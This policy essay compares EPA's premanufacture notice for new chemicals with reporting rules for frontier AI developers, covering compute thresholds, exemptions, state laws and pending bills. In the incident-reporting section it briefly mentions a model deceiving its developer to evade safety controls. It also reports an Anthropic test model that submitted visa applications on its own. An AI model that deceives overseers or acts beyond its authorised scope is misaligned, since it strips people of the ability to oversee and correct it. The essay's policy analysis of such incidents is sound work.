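# Lessons from new-chemical premarket notification for reporting frontier AI development

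## What a premanufacture notice is and why it bears on AI

A premanufacture notice is a filing that a company must send to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days before it makes or imports a new chemical for commercial use. Section 5 of the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), the 1976 law on industrial chemicals, requires the notice, and companies have filed them since 1979. The company describes the chemical, how it plans to make and use it, who may come into contact with it, and what the company knows about its potential harms. EPA reviews the notice and can restrict or block the chemical.

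Governments have begun to write similar rules for artificial intelligence that require the companies training the largest models to report to a public authority on those models and their dangers. The chemical notice has been in use for more than four decades, and throughout that time EPA has depended on the companies it regulates for much of what it knows.

### Why Congress created the notice

Before 1976, pesticides, drugs and food additives faced federal controls before sale. For most other solvents, dyes, plastics and metals, agencies relied largely on air and water pollution laws, which applied only when a substance was released into the environment. The Council on Environmental Quality, a White House advisory body, studied this gap in 1971 and concluded that such controls generally "deal with a problem only after it is manifest". A 1977 legislative history, *The Toxic Substances Control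 Act of 1976*, traces the Act to that study. The Council counted more than 9,000 synthetic organic compounds in commercial use, each in amounts above 1,000 pounds, and estimated that 300 to 500 new ones were introduced each year.

Manufacturers were using vinyl chloride throughout the plastics industry when researchers found that it caused a rare liver cancer in exposed workers. It had killed at least 15 Americans by July 1975, when EPA's deputy administrator, John Quarles, asked a House subcommittee for a law requiring notice before marketing. He did not claim that notice would catch every hazard. According to EPA's *Quarles Testifies on the Need for Toxic Substances Act* (1975), he thought it "highly speculative" that scientists could have foreseen the threat of fluorocarbons to the ozone layer when companies first sold them as refrigerants and aerosols. A notice can pass on only what a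 firm knows, and nobody yet knew about the threat to ozone.

Quarles also argued that early notice would save industry money, because a firm that learns of a danger before it builds a plant loses less than one that learns afterwards. EPA estimated that the proposed law would cost $80 million to $140 million a year, compared with 1974 sales of about $72 billion in the most affected part of the industry. Much of the industry still lobbied hard against the bill.

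Congress took five years to settle how much power the notice should give EPA. President Nixon's 1971 proposal would have let EPA restrict hazardous chemicals and prescribe tests, but it did not include screening new chemicals before sale, which Congress added. Senator William Spong wanted EPA to certify, before marketing, that every new chemical had met its testing requirements. A Senate committee rejected the idea, and the Senate chose a 90-day notice with test results instead. The House wanted screening only for substances that EPA had identified in advance as likely dangers. Two Congresses ended without a law. In late 1975, Representative Bob Eckhardt helped break the deadlock by proposing a compromise that would screen all new chemicals but not mixtures.

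The remaining dispute was over whether EPA could keep a chemical off the market on its own authority. Under the compromise, EPA could propose an order limiting or prohibiting a chemical when the agency had too little information to judge the chemical and it might present an unreasonable risk, or when large-scale production was expected to cause substantial exposure. If the manufacturer objected, EPA generally had to ask a federal court for an injunction. President Ford signed the bill on October 11, 1976.

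The conference report on the final text, the U.S. Senate's *Toxic Substances Control Act* (1976), states that the best time to find out what a substance does is before commercial production begins, because regulators can then prevent the harm and any restriction does the least damage to jobs and investment. The statute itself, the U.S. Congress' *Toxic Substances Control Act* (1976), has two conflicting aims. It makes the companies that make and process chemicals responsible for developing data on their effects, but it also requires EPA to use its authority so as not to "impede unduly" technological innovation.

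### From laboratory to Inventory

For example, Pellworth Coatings, an imaginary paint company in Ohio, wants a hardener that cures faster in cold weather. One of its chemists makes a few grams of a molecule that seems to work.

At this stage Pellworth owes EPA nothing. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Premanufacture Notification* (1983), which holds the detailed rules in their current form, exempts small quantities made solely for research and development. A technically qualified person must use the substance or supervise its use, and Pellworth must warn those who work with it of any health risk it has reason to suspect. (For work confined to a laboratory with prudent handling, it need not search its files for such risks.)

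Once Pellworth decides to sell the hardener, it has to find out whether the chemical counts as new. A chemical is new if it is missing from the TSCA Inventory, EPA's list of chemicals in US commerce. Searching the public list may not show whether the hardener is on the Inventory, because some entries appear there only under a generic name that doesn't identify the exact substance. Pellworth can ask EPA to search the confidential part of the Inventory, but EPA answers only companies with a genuine intention to manufacture. Pellworth sends a signed statement, an outline of its research, the intended use and an infrared spectrum of the molecule. EPA replies within 30 days. In this story the hardener is new.

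Pellworth may now discuss the filing with EPA staff, which the agency encourages, before completing an electronic form. EPA asks for the chemical's identity and structure, a diagram of the production process, planned volume, byproducts, intended use, releases to the environment, disposal and human exposure. Pellworth must also submit the health and environmental test data in its possession or control, "regardless of their age, quality, or results", and describe other relevant data that it knows of or could reasonably find. If it claims any of this as a business secret, it supplies a second copy with the secrets removed. This step already has a link to AI, because since September 2025 a company has been able to request priority review if its chemical supports a qualifying data center project, such as one that adds more than 100 megawatts of electrical load.

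EPA staff first spend two or three days checking that the notice is complete, and the 90 days do not start unless it is. EPA then announces the filing in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, with a generic name in place of the real one if Pellworth has claimed secrecy. Specialists estimate how toxic the hardener may be, how much of it will escape and who will breathe or touch it. If a laboratory sends Pellworth a new toxicity result during the review, Pellworth must pass it on to EPA within ten days. EPA can extend the review by up to 90 more days for good cause, and Pellworth can ask to suspend it.

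The review ends in a decision about risk. The GAO's *Assessment of New Chemical Regulation Under the Toxic Substances Control Act*, an early study by Congress's audit office, described possible restrictions ranging from a label to a ban. Suppose EPA allows the hardener on condition that workers wear gloves. Pellworth makes its first commercial batch and files a short notice of commencement, and EPA adds the chemical to the Inventory. The hardener is no longer new, so a competitor does not have to file a premanufacture notice to make it.

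### Notification, approval and incident reporting

Pellworth's filing is a form of notification, which people often confuse with approval and incident reporting. Under notification, a firm tells the regulator what it is about to do and may go ahead unless the regulator steps in. Under approval, the firm must wait until the regulator agrees. Under incident reporting, the regulator hears about a failure or near miss after it has happened.

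Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, define approval regulation as a regime in which the regulator makes a firm carry out tests and then uses the results to decide whether the firm may proceed. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates new drugs this way. Because a company needs the regulator's approval, it will run the trials the regulator wants, using the regulator's methods. Carpenter and Ezell distinguish approval regulation from rules that only require a developer to report test results, and from the "adverse event" reports that drug companies file once a medicine is on sale.

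The premanufacture notice began as a notification that gave EPA a chance to intervene, and it has since moved toward approval. Wiley Rein's *What The 'New TSCA' Has Accomplished—and What Comes Next* (2026) explains that a company could once start manufacturing if the 90 days passed without an objection, but EPA must now document a finding on each chemical. The process is still less demanding than the FDA model, because TSCA does not generally require a company to run new safety tests before it files. TSCA also has its own form of after-the-fact reporting, the substantial risk notice, for companies that find evidence of danger.

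### What carries over to AI

*Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. Lawmakers like it as a trigger for AI rules because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is no finished model to test. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set its main reporting threshold at 10^26 operations. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, took an estimated 3.14 × 10^23, less than a three-hundredth of that.

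A model's *weights* are the numbers it acquires in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model or alter it, so a thief who copies them has in effect taken the product. Some developers publish their weights, while others keep them on their own servers and sell access.

*Capability evaluations* test what a model can do, for example whether it can break into a computer network or guide a novice through making a pathogen. They are roughly equivalent to toxicity studies for a chemical, but a model may have an ability that the testers fail to draw out.

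*Post-training* is the further training that follows the main run, often with human ratings of the model's answers. It can change a model's behavior and abilities considerably, so a developer that reports on a model in March may have a noticeably different one by June under the same name. TSCA, by contrast, defines a chemical substance by its "particular molecular identity", so the hardener that Pellworth sells in ten years will still be the molecule it described in its notice.

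The underlying problem is nonetheless the same. EPA relies on Pellworth to report what its chemists saw in the laboratory. Likewise, a developer that finds its model can help design a weapon is the first to know, and often the only one. In both cases, disclosing a bad result may delay the product, restrict it or keep it off the market. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, describe an "inherent information deficit" between industry and government. They want developers to tell government about current and upcoming training runs, and to share evidence of dangerous capabilities with government, outside experts and other developers. To encourage reporting, only developers that contribute reports would receive them. That gives a company some reason to share lessons about safety, but less reason to volunteer a finding that could stop a launch.

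Writers on AI have mostly looked to other kinds of regulation for guidance. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus asked Congress in 2023 for an "FDA-like regulatory regime", and several proposals for licensing large models followed. Carpenter and Ezell doubt that the drug model would transfer to AI in any simple form. Drug regulators deal with a defined molecule, mostly know which harms to look for, and see trial results at about the same time as the company does. None of that holds reliably for advanced AI. Kolt and colleagues draw on reporting in aviation, finance and healthcare. A 2026 law review note, *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, uses nineteenth-century steamboat laws, the 1906 food and drug laws and the Red Flag Acts to explain the weaknesses of California's Senate Bill 1047, an AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. One criticism it collects is that developers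 who assess and report their own risks may comply only superficially.

The chemical notice has had much less attention, although in one respect it is a closer match to AI reporting than drug approval is. The FDA watches a clinical trial, whereas EPA first hears of Pellworth's research when the company decides to file or asks about the Inventory, and then works from data the company chose to produce. A government that receives a report on a training run is in much the same position. Little published work makes this comparison, so most lessons carried from chemicals to AI are inferences, and each has to be checked against the differences between a molecule and a model.

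Chemical notification has four recurring problems. The first is confidentiality. Pellworth can claim the identity of its hardener as a business secret, which leaves outsiders little means of checking EPA's judgment. The second is missing data, since a company that has never tested its chemical has no results to submit. The third is EPA's limited capacity, and the 90 days run whether or not it has enough toxicologists. The fourth is under-reporting. If a rat study turns out badly, someone at Pellworth has to decide whether to submit it, and EPA may never learn that the study exists.

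## What frontier AI developers must report now

No US law now in force makes a company tell the government when it starts a large training run. The European Union requires notice from companies that put very large models on its market, wherever they train them. The US federal government also required notice for a little over a year, until President Trump revoked the order that imposed the requirement. Current US reporting duties come mainly from California and apply when a developer releases a model, studies the risks of using one internally, or discovers that something has gone wrong.

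Reporting duties for AI developers come in three kinds. The first is to notify the regulator that a training run for a large model is planned, under way or complete, which is the closest match to Pellworth's filing. The second is to publish information about a finished model, or let officials test it, before release. The third is to report incidents, such as the theft of a model's weights, and, under some rules, test results that show what a model could help someone do.

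The table sorts the main laws and executive orders by kind of duty. A dash means that no such duty appears in the rule or in published comparisons of these laws.

| Rule | Notice of a training run | Before or at release | Incidents and findings | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | To the European Commission, within two weeks | Report on each model to the EU's AI Office, for companies that sign the Code | Serious incidents, to the AI Office | Duties apply since August 2025 |
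| California SB 53 | — | Public report on each new model | Incidents and risk summaries, to the Office of Emergency Services | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | — | Public safety framework | Incidents, to the state | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | — | Public safety framework and outside evaluation | Incidents, to the state | Enacted in 2026 |
| Executive Order 14110 (2023) | To the federal government | — | Safety test results, to the federal government | Revoked in January 2025 |
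| Executive Order 14409 (2026) | — | Voluntary government access | — | In effect, with its framework unpublished |

### Notice of a training run

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, places its heaviest duties on "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", meaning models that can do many tasks and are powerful enough to cause harm on a large scale. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group once its training has used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the usual American threshold. Under Article 52, the company that puts the model on the EU market must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting this condition, or of learning that it will.

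The second of those dates makes the rule something like a training-run notice. Developers reserve chips and budget the number of operations well before a run ends, as the Act's preamble notes, so a company will usually know in advance that it will cross the threshold. The duty to notify will therefore often arise before or during the run. But the notice has less force than Pellworth's, because nothing in Article 52 obliges a developer to stop training while the Commission reads it, whereas Pellworth cannot make its hardener until EPA has finished its review.

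The duty also depends on whether the model is deployed in the EU. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for AI lab staff published by the evaluation group METR, explains that the Act's safety requirements bind every frontier company that has trained a model above the threshold and deployed it in the EU, unless the company obtains a waiver from the AI Office, the Commission's unit for these models. A developer that trains a model purely for its own use and keeps it out of Europe may owe no notice. The guide says the Commission would begin enforcement in August 2026, a year after the duties started to apply.

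The American rule required more information about developers' internal work. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry for national defense. It applied to companies that were developing very large models or had shown an intent to develop one. They had to report their current and planned training, who held the model weights, how the weights were protected, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to draw out dangerous behavior.

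Companies with very large computing clusters also had to report them, including their location and computing power. This could have given the government an independent check on whether developers were reporting their training runs, because officials could have asked about any cluster that was big enough for a frontier run but had no run reported. EPA has no comparable way to notice that Pellworth's chemists are working on something new.

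In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed requiring the reports quarterly, but it had not finalized the rule when President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. The reporting duty had lasted less than fifteen months, too little time to produce evidence comparable to that from four decades of chemical notices.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. A company can therefore come under the law on the first day of a training run, but it does not have to announce the run, and its public report on the model is not due until release. A large developer must publish a general safety framework in the meantime, but the framework describes how the company handles risk and need not mention any particular run.

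Kodama and Chen describe New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act as close to SB 53, except that it requires faster incident reports and a more detailed framework, so it probably leaves the same gap. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, compared nine state, European and industry frameworks, including Illinois's SB 315. The four measures common to all nine were a written safety framework, its publication, an assessment of risks and steps to reduce those risks; they did not include notice of a training run.

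### Publication and access before release

Under SB 53, every frontier developer must publish a "transparency report" on its website by the time it deploys a new or substantially modified model. The report gives the release date, the kinds of output the model produces, its intended uses and a way for users to contact the company (National Law Review, *California's SB 53*, 2026). It doesn't include test data, whereas Pellworth would have to send EPA any test data it had.

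Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must report more. They must summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk in the transparency report. They must also publish their safety framework, which describes how they assess these risks, secure unreleased model weights and govern internal use of their models, and review it every year. The state can fine a developer that breaks its own framework, although the developer decides much of what the framework promises.

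SB 53 does not require anyone outside the company to check those assessments. According to CSIS, California's legislators added a requirement to hire a third-party evaluator in July 2025 but removed it before the bill was final. The final law only requires developers to disclose whether they used one. New York's bill began with a similar requirement, which was removed after fierce opposition. Illinois kept the requirement in SB 315. That bill had become law by October 2026, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), an American Enterprise Institute study of the three states' laws. All three laws focus on the companies that develop the largest models. SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, would also have imposed duties on auditors and on companies that sell computing power.

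In Europe, the call for outside evaluation comes from a Code of Practice that companies can follow to show they comply with the AI Act. The Act itself does not mandate such evaluation. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the Code's safety chapter. Signatories agree to bring in independent evaluators for each new frontier model unless it is as safe as one already assessed. Kodama and Chen note that the Code recommends giving evaluators at least twenty business days of access before release. Signatories also send the AI Office a report on each model's risks around the time they put it on the market. Meta declined to sign, so it must show by other means that it complies with the Act.

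The US federal government has no law of this kind, though it came close to one in 2026. In April, Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model reportedly able to find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. The White House then considered a government review of the most capable models before release. On June 2, it instead issued Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which required agencies to design a voluntary framework within 60 days.

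Under that framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides, using a classified test of the model's hacking ability. If the model qualifies, the developer can give officials access to it for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order explicitly does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. Because the test covers only hacking, a model that could help someone make a pathogen but has no unusual hacking ability would seem to fall outside the framework.

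How voluntary this is in practice is disputed. CBS News reported in September that the White House had finalized the framework in August but had not released it (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, an October article in the legal publication Lawfare, calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system and notes that outsiders do not know which models it covers. The government has shown that it can restrict a model without a licensing law. Ten days after the order, it used export controls to bar people who were not US citizens from two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, according to CSIS.

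Separately, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests advanced models. By June 2026 it had agreements with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI to evaluate their models before release. These agreements let federal testers work with a model directly, which EPA seldom does with a new chemical. The agreements are voluntary, however, and a developer that has not signed one has no obligations to CAISI.

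### Reports of incidents and findings

SB 53 requires every frontier developer to report a "critical safety incident" to the California Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. Examples include a loss of control or a theft of weights that injures someone, and a model that deceives its developer to get around safety controls. Large developers must also send the office summaries, usually every three months, of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from using their models internally.

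New York will require incident reports within 72 hours when the RAISE Act takes effect in January. The law also provides for an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Signatories to the EU Code report serious incidents to the AI Office, on deadlines that vary with the harm. They must then report the root cause and how they responded.

Most of these rules cover things that have already gone wrong. If a developer found in testing that its unreleased model could guide a novice through making a pathogen, that would not ordinarily be a critical safety incident under SB 53, since the test injured nobody and the model did not escape or deceive anyone. A large developer might have to mention the result in its next quarterly summary, if it had assessed the risk of using the model internally. A smaller developer could apparently wait to report it. TSCA is stricter in the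 equivalent case. If a rat study suggests that Pellworth's hardener presents a substantial risk, the company must send EPA a substantial risk notice even if no worker has fallen ill.

Federal incident reporting so far rests on political pressure. In October 2026 President Trump set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force's leaders warned AI companies they would not tolerate "delayed notification". Its first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Emil Michael, a vice chair, is to build a system for laboratories to give early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards). But the first official meeting, on October 15, did not discuss any new laws or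 rules. The task force has until about mid-February 2027, 120 days after that meeting, to settle how the government should handle the technology.

It builds on an accord that Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed on September 29. The companies promised internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to study the auditor's reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). According to its text, it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time.

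In early December the companies agreed to hire the auditors by December 31 and to have minimum standards for their controls in place by the end of January. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Under the accord, they report their findings to each company's own board, so the companies could do everything they promised without a bad finding reaching a government official.

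### Bills before Congress

Congress has passed none of the bills that would require reporting. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

The House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) comes closest to TSCA's substantial risk notice. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill on June 25, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). The bill would give developers seven days to tell the secretary of commerce about certain events and capabilities. The capabilities include speeding up attacks on critical infrastructure and helping people build weapons they could not otherwise have made. Developers would also have to report near misses that only luck kept from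 becoming serious. The pathogen result from the earlier example would probably have to be reported, whether or not the model had been released.

Within 180 days of the bill's enactment, the secretary would designate the models and developers it covers. The bill itself names no companies and sets no computing threshold. It would not require developers to give notice of a training run, so the government would still learn of a model only after its developer had seen something alarming.

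Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, proposed the broader FRONTIER Act on July 23 with five cosponsors, including the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The July version, as described in the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act*, resembles SB 53 but would apply nationally and add more supervision. All frontier developers would publish transparency reports and send incident reports to a new under secretary of commerce. Large developers would also undergo annual audits, register with the under secretary, and report catastrophic risks arising from their models, including from internal use. The very largest would have to retain a licensed outside organization with access to unredacted records at any time. The government would learn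 from registration which companies were large developers, but not when any of them began a training run.

The July version would also have stopped states from imposing similar new obligations. Its stated targets were SB 53, RAISE and SB 315. Trahan has since revised the bill so that it no longer overrides stronger state laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Obernolte has not formally signed on to the new version, though he and Trahan are still talking.

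Senate Majority Leader John Thune began work on a separate bill with Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, let the government block certain releases and override state laws. The senators also debated letting the commerce secretary request proof that developers were taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Under that proposal, developers would have had to report only when asked. The senators had published no text by mid-September, and the talks had stalled by the end of the month (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

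Two stronger proposals followed in early December. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3. It would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which is full licensing. The SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, is still a discussion draft. Its sponsors released an outline in November, and the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) lists mandatory safety frameworks and incident reports among its terms. The draft goes further and would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal use or release.

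SAFE would also let CAISI limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities, or limit the "inputs" used to develop them. Hashim and colleagues consider this provision the most important part of the draft. Computing power is one of those inputs, and CAISI could hardly enforce a limit on it without learning about training runs as they happened. So although SAFE is mainly about testing, it might bring back a form of the notice that the 2023 order required. Most of SAFE's measures would take effect only 18 months after passage.

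Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

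## Deciding who must notify and when

A company must file a premanufacture notice for any chemical that is not on the TSCA Inventory, even a harmless one. The requirement depends on novelty, and EPA considers hazard only after it receives the notice, so a company making a poisonous chemical already on the Inventory does not have to file.

This makes the duty easy to apply. Pellworth can tell that it must file without knowing whether its hardener is dangerous, and it can't escape the duty by never testing the hardener. The drawback is that EPA spends time on many low-risk new chemicals, while older and sometimes more dangerous ones need no notice.

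The rules also determine who files when two companies share the work. Suppose Pellworth hires a contract manufacturer to make the hardener for it alone. If Pellworth specifies the molecule and controls the quantity and the basic process, the Code of Federal Regulations requires Pellworth to file. The same question arises in AI when a developer trains its model on rented computers. The developer would report under the same reasoning, because it decides what to train and for how long.

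### Exemptions from the full notice

Several kinds of new chemical can skip the full notice. The routes differ greatly in how much EPA sees.

| Route | Main conditions | What EPA receives |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | Small quantities, solely for research, under a technically qualified person | Nothing |
| Test marketing | A set amount, a set number of customers and a limited period | An application, which EPA decides within 45 days |
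| Low volume | At most 10,000 kilograms a year, and a finding of no unreasonable risk | A shorter notice procedure, with a 30-day review |
| Low release and exposure | Little release to the environment, little human exposure, and the same finding | A shorter notice procedure, with a 30-day review |
| Polymers | Polymers that meet EPA's criteria, which since 2010 exclude many fluorinated ones | A yearly report |

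The research exemption has no limit in kilograms. A company may make as much of a chemical as its research reasonably requires, but it loses the exemption if it puts any of the chemical to another commercial use. The company files nothing, so it alone judges whether it qualifies. The rules for exempt polymers are almost as light. According to EPA's *Summary of Accomplishments*, since May 1995 companies have not had to file for each exempt polymer. They report by January 31 on the previous year, so EPA may learn of a polymer months after production began.

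EPA does review each low-volume and low-release request. EPA's *Updates to New Chemicals Regulations Under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)* (2024) explains that applicants supply largely the same information as for a full review, but EPA has a third of the time and cannot order tests or restrictions. It can grant the request, deny it, or persuade the applicant to write limits into it. A low-volume exemption covers only the company that asked for it. The chemical stays off the Inventory, and the next company to make it has to file too.

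*The TSCA Backlog* (2026), a page from the American Chemistry Council, the industry's trade association, calls the low-volume route "the front door for specialty innovation". It cites chemicals for making computer chips and batteries, where a few thousand kilograms a year can matter a great deal.

Companies have come to rely on this route. EPA's *New Chemical Program Statistics Prior to June 22, 2016* lists 13,267 low-volume filings and 40,151 full premanufacture notices since 1979, or about one low-volume filing for every three full notices. Since June 2016, low-volume filings have outnumbered full notices, 2,648 to 2,436 as of August 2025, according to EPA's *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA*. The more recent low-volume count includes changes to earlier exemptions.

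Both kinds of filing have declined, but full notices have declined faster, from 589 in fiscal year 2015 to 167 in 2024. Since 2016 EPA has had to make a finding on every full notice, which may have pushed companies toward exemption requests, though the counts can't show why any company chose one. EPA granted 79 percent of the exemption requests it had completed by August 2025 (2,065 of 2,610), and it denied none in fiscal year 2019.

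### How PFAS came through the low-volume route

PFAS are a large family of fluorinated chemicals that last for a very long time in the environment. EPA has granted more than 600 low-volume exemptions for them. The limit of 10,000 kilograms a year is a reasonable test of low risk for a chemical that breaks down, but small releases of a persistent chemical can add up year after year.

The Environmental Defense Fund (2020), an advocacy group, found that EPA was quickly approving most of the PFAS that companies submitted through exemptions. Outsiders had little chance to object, because EPA did not post applications for low-volume exemptions online until April 2020.

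A year later EPA (2021) announced a stricter policy. It then reviewed eight low-volume exemption requests for PFAS and found all eight ineligible, because it had identified risks or could not resolve the uncertainties in 30 days. The December 2024 rule barred PFAS from the low-volume and low-release exemptions starting on January 17, 2025, so a company with a new PFAS must now file a full premanufacture notice. The rule also ended default clearance for every kind of exemption it covered, so a company can no longer start production just because 30 days have passed without an EPA decision.

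Some commenters objected that PFAS vary too much to be treated as one group, and that EPA had not shown that all of them were risky. EPA agreed that they vary, but answered that the exclusion was procedural and that it was not making a finding about the risk of any PFAS. So little data existed on most of them that EPA did not expect to be able to make the required safety finding in 30 days, and it treated that uncertainty as grounds for a longer review. An AI regulator could likewise require a longer review for a small model whose abilities testers don't yet know how to measure.

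The 2024 rule left the old exemptions in place. EPA has asked companies to give them up voluntarily, and its *PFAS Low Volume Exemption Stewardship Program* page, last updated in September 2026, lists 58 withdrawals, fewer than one in ten of the exemptions. Eleven months after the program began, Environmental Defense Fund put the withdrawals at less than 3 percent and called the result predictable, since a company that keeps its exemption faces no penalty. A late correction to an AI threshold could be even less effective, because EPA can revoke an exemption and stop production, but nobody can recall a model's weights once the developer has published them.

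Congress may make the exemptions harder to change. A 2026 Senate draft would write modified versions of the low-volume and low-release exemptions into the statute, according to Arnold & Porter's *The Chemical Compound* (2026), a law firm's newsletter.

### When an old chemical gets a new use

EPA's order requiring workers to wear gloves when handling the hardener applies only to Pellworth. Once the hardener is on the Inventory, a competitor could make it without requiring gloves and without notifying anyone.

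EPA can close this gap with a significant new use rule, which lists uses of a particular chemical that require a new notice. For the hardener, the rule could list any use without gloves. A company planning such a use, including Pellworth's competitor, would have to file a significant new use notice at least 90 days before starting. EPA reviews this notice much as it reviews a premanufacture notice, and the company must wait for EPA's finding.

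EPA has to decide in advance which changes matter for each chemical, and it does so through significant new use rules. By June 2016 it had issued 1,557 of these rules after reviewing premanufacture notices, but it had received only 56 significant new use notices since 1979. The low count may mean that most companies stay within the permitted uses, in which case the rules act as lasting restrictions, or it may mean that companies are ignoring the rules or have never heard of them. A company can easily miss a rule when the chemical's identity is confidential, because EPA then identifies the chemical only by a generic name. Under the 2024 rule, EPA can now tell exemption holders when a significant new use rule covers their chemical.

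### Compute, money and capability

Novelty would be a poor trigger for reporting AI models, because anyone who adjusts a small model on a laptop has, in a sense, made a new one, and no Inventory exists to check it against. Lawmakers have instead tried to identify the models and companies that deserve a regulator's attention by training compute, the developer's revenue or spending, and what the model can do.

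Compute is the most common trigger. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, notes that compute is easy to measure and verify and can be predicted before training. But compute is only a proxy for capability, which is itself only a proxy for risk. President Biden's 2023 order roughly adjusted for hazard by setting a much lower threshold, 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

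Once a developer is covered, how much it must do usually depends on its finances, as with SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) counts a frontier developer as "large" if, over the past 36 months, it had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. The spending test covers a company that has raised a lot of money from investors but sells little.

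A capability trigger targets the danger most directly, which is why it can discourage testing. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, warn that if a dangerous property brings a developer under the law, the developer has a reason not to look for it. Dean Ball is a policy researcher who later joined the White House science office, and Ketan Ramakrishnan teaches law at Yale. They add that dangerous abilities may emerge during training, when they are hardest to measure. The trigger for a premanufacture notice avoids this problem because Pellworth must file regardless of what it knows about the hardener.

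### A worked example

A common rule of thumb for the training compute of a language model is

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

The parameters are mostly the model's weights, and the tokens are the word fragments it is trained on. Processing a token takes roughly two operations per parameter, and working out how each parameter should change during training takes roughly four more.

Take a model with 10^12 parameters and 1.5 × 10^13 training tokens:

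6 × 10^12 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^25 operations.

The run passes the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations when it is one-ninth complete, which is day 10 if it lasts 90 days at a steady pace. It ends 10^25 operations short of the American threshold of 10^26, so the model crosses that threshold only if later training adds more than 10^25 operations.

Post-training might well push this model over the American threshold of "more than" 10^26. Ball and Ramakrishnan reported in 2025 that observers put post-training at 10 to 20 percent of a model's total training compute. At 10 percent, this model's total is exactly 10^26, just short of the threshold. At 20 percent, it is 1.125 × 10^26, which is above it. A modest difference in post-training, or in how the company counts it, therefore determines whether the American rules apply.

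Under the EU's two-week rule, a developer that noticed only on day 10 that it had to notify would owe its notice by day 24. In practice, it would have planned for 9 × 10^25 operations from the start, so if it intended to sell the model in the EU, the two weeks would probably begin before the run did.

No current American law would require notice of the run. If post-training took the model over 10^26 operations, SB 53 would apply, but the developer would not have to report on that model until its release. The Biden order would have required notice of the run if the company planned to take the model over that threshold.

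The July FRONTIER text would require a large developer to register within 90 days of first qualifying, or a year after enactment if that is later. The developer would have to report on the model by the time it is deployed. Under the AI Incident Reporting Act, the seven-day reporting period would start only when the developer discovered a reportable capability. European regulators could therefore learn of a model before training starts, while US regulators under that act might learn of it only after a bad test result.

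### What a compute threshold can miss

Developers can make a small model much better by training it on a larger model's answers, a technique called *distillation*. Suppose the developer in the example uses its big model to write 10^13 tokens of text and trains a model with 10^11 parameters on them. By the same formula, training the small model takes 6 × 10^24 operations, below even the EU's line. Writing the text takes the big model about 2 × 10^25 more, since it only processes each token and doesn't learn from it. If that work counts, the total is 2.6 × 10^25, well over the EU line. The questions that Ball and Ramakrishnan list as unsettled include whether to count the computing used to generate such synthetic data and whether to count failed runs twice.

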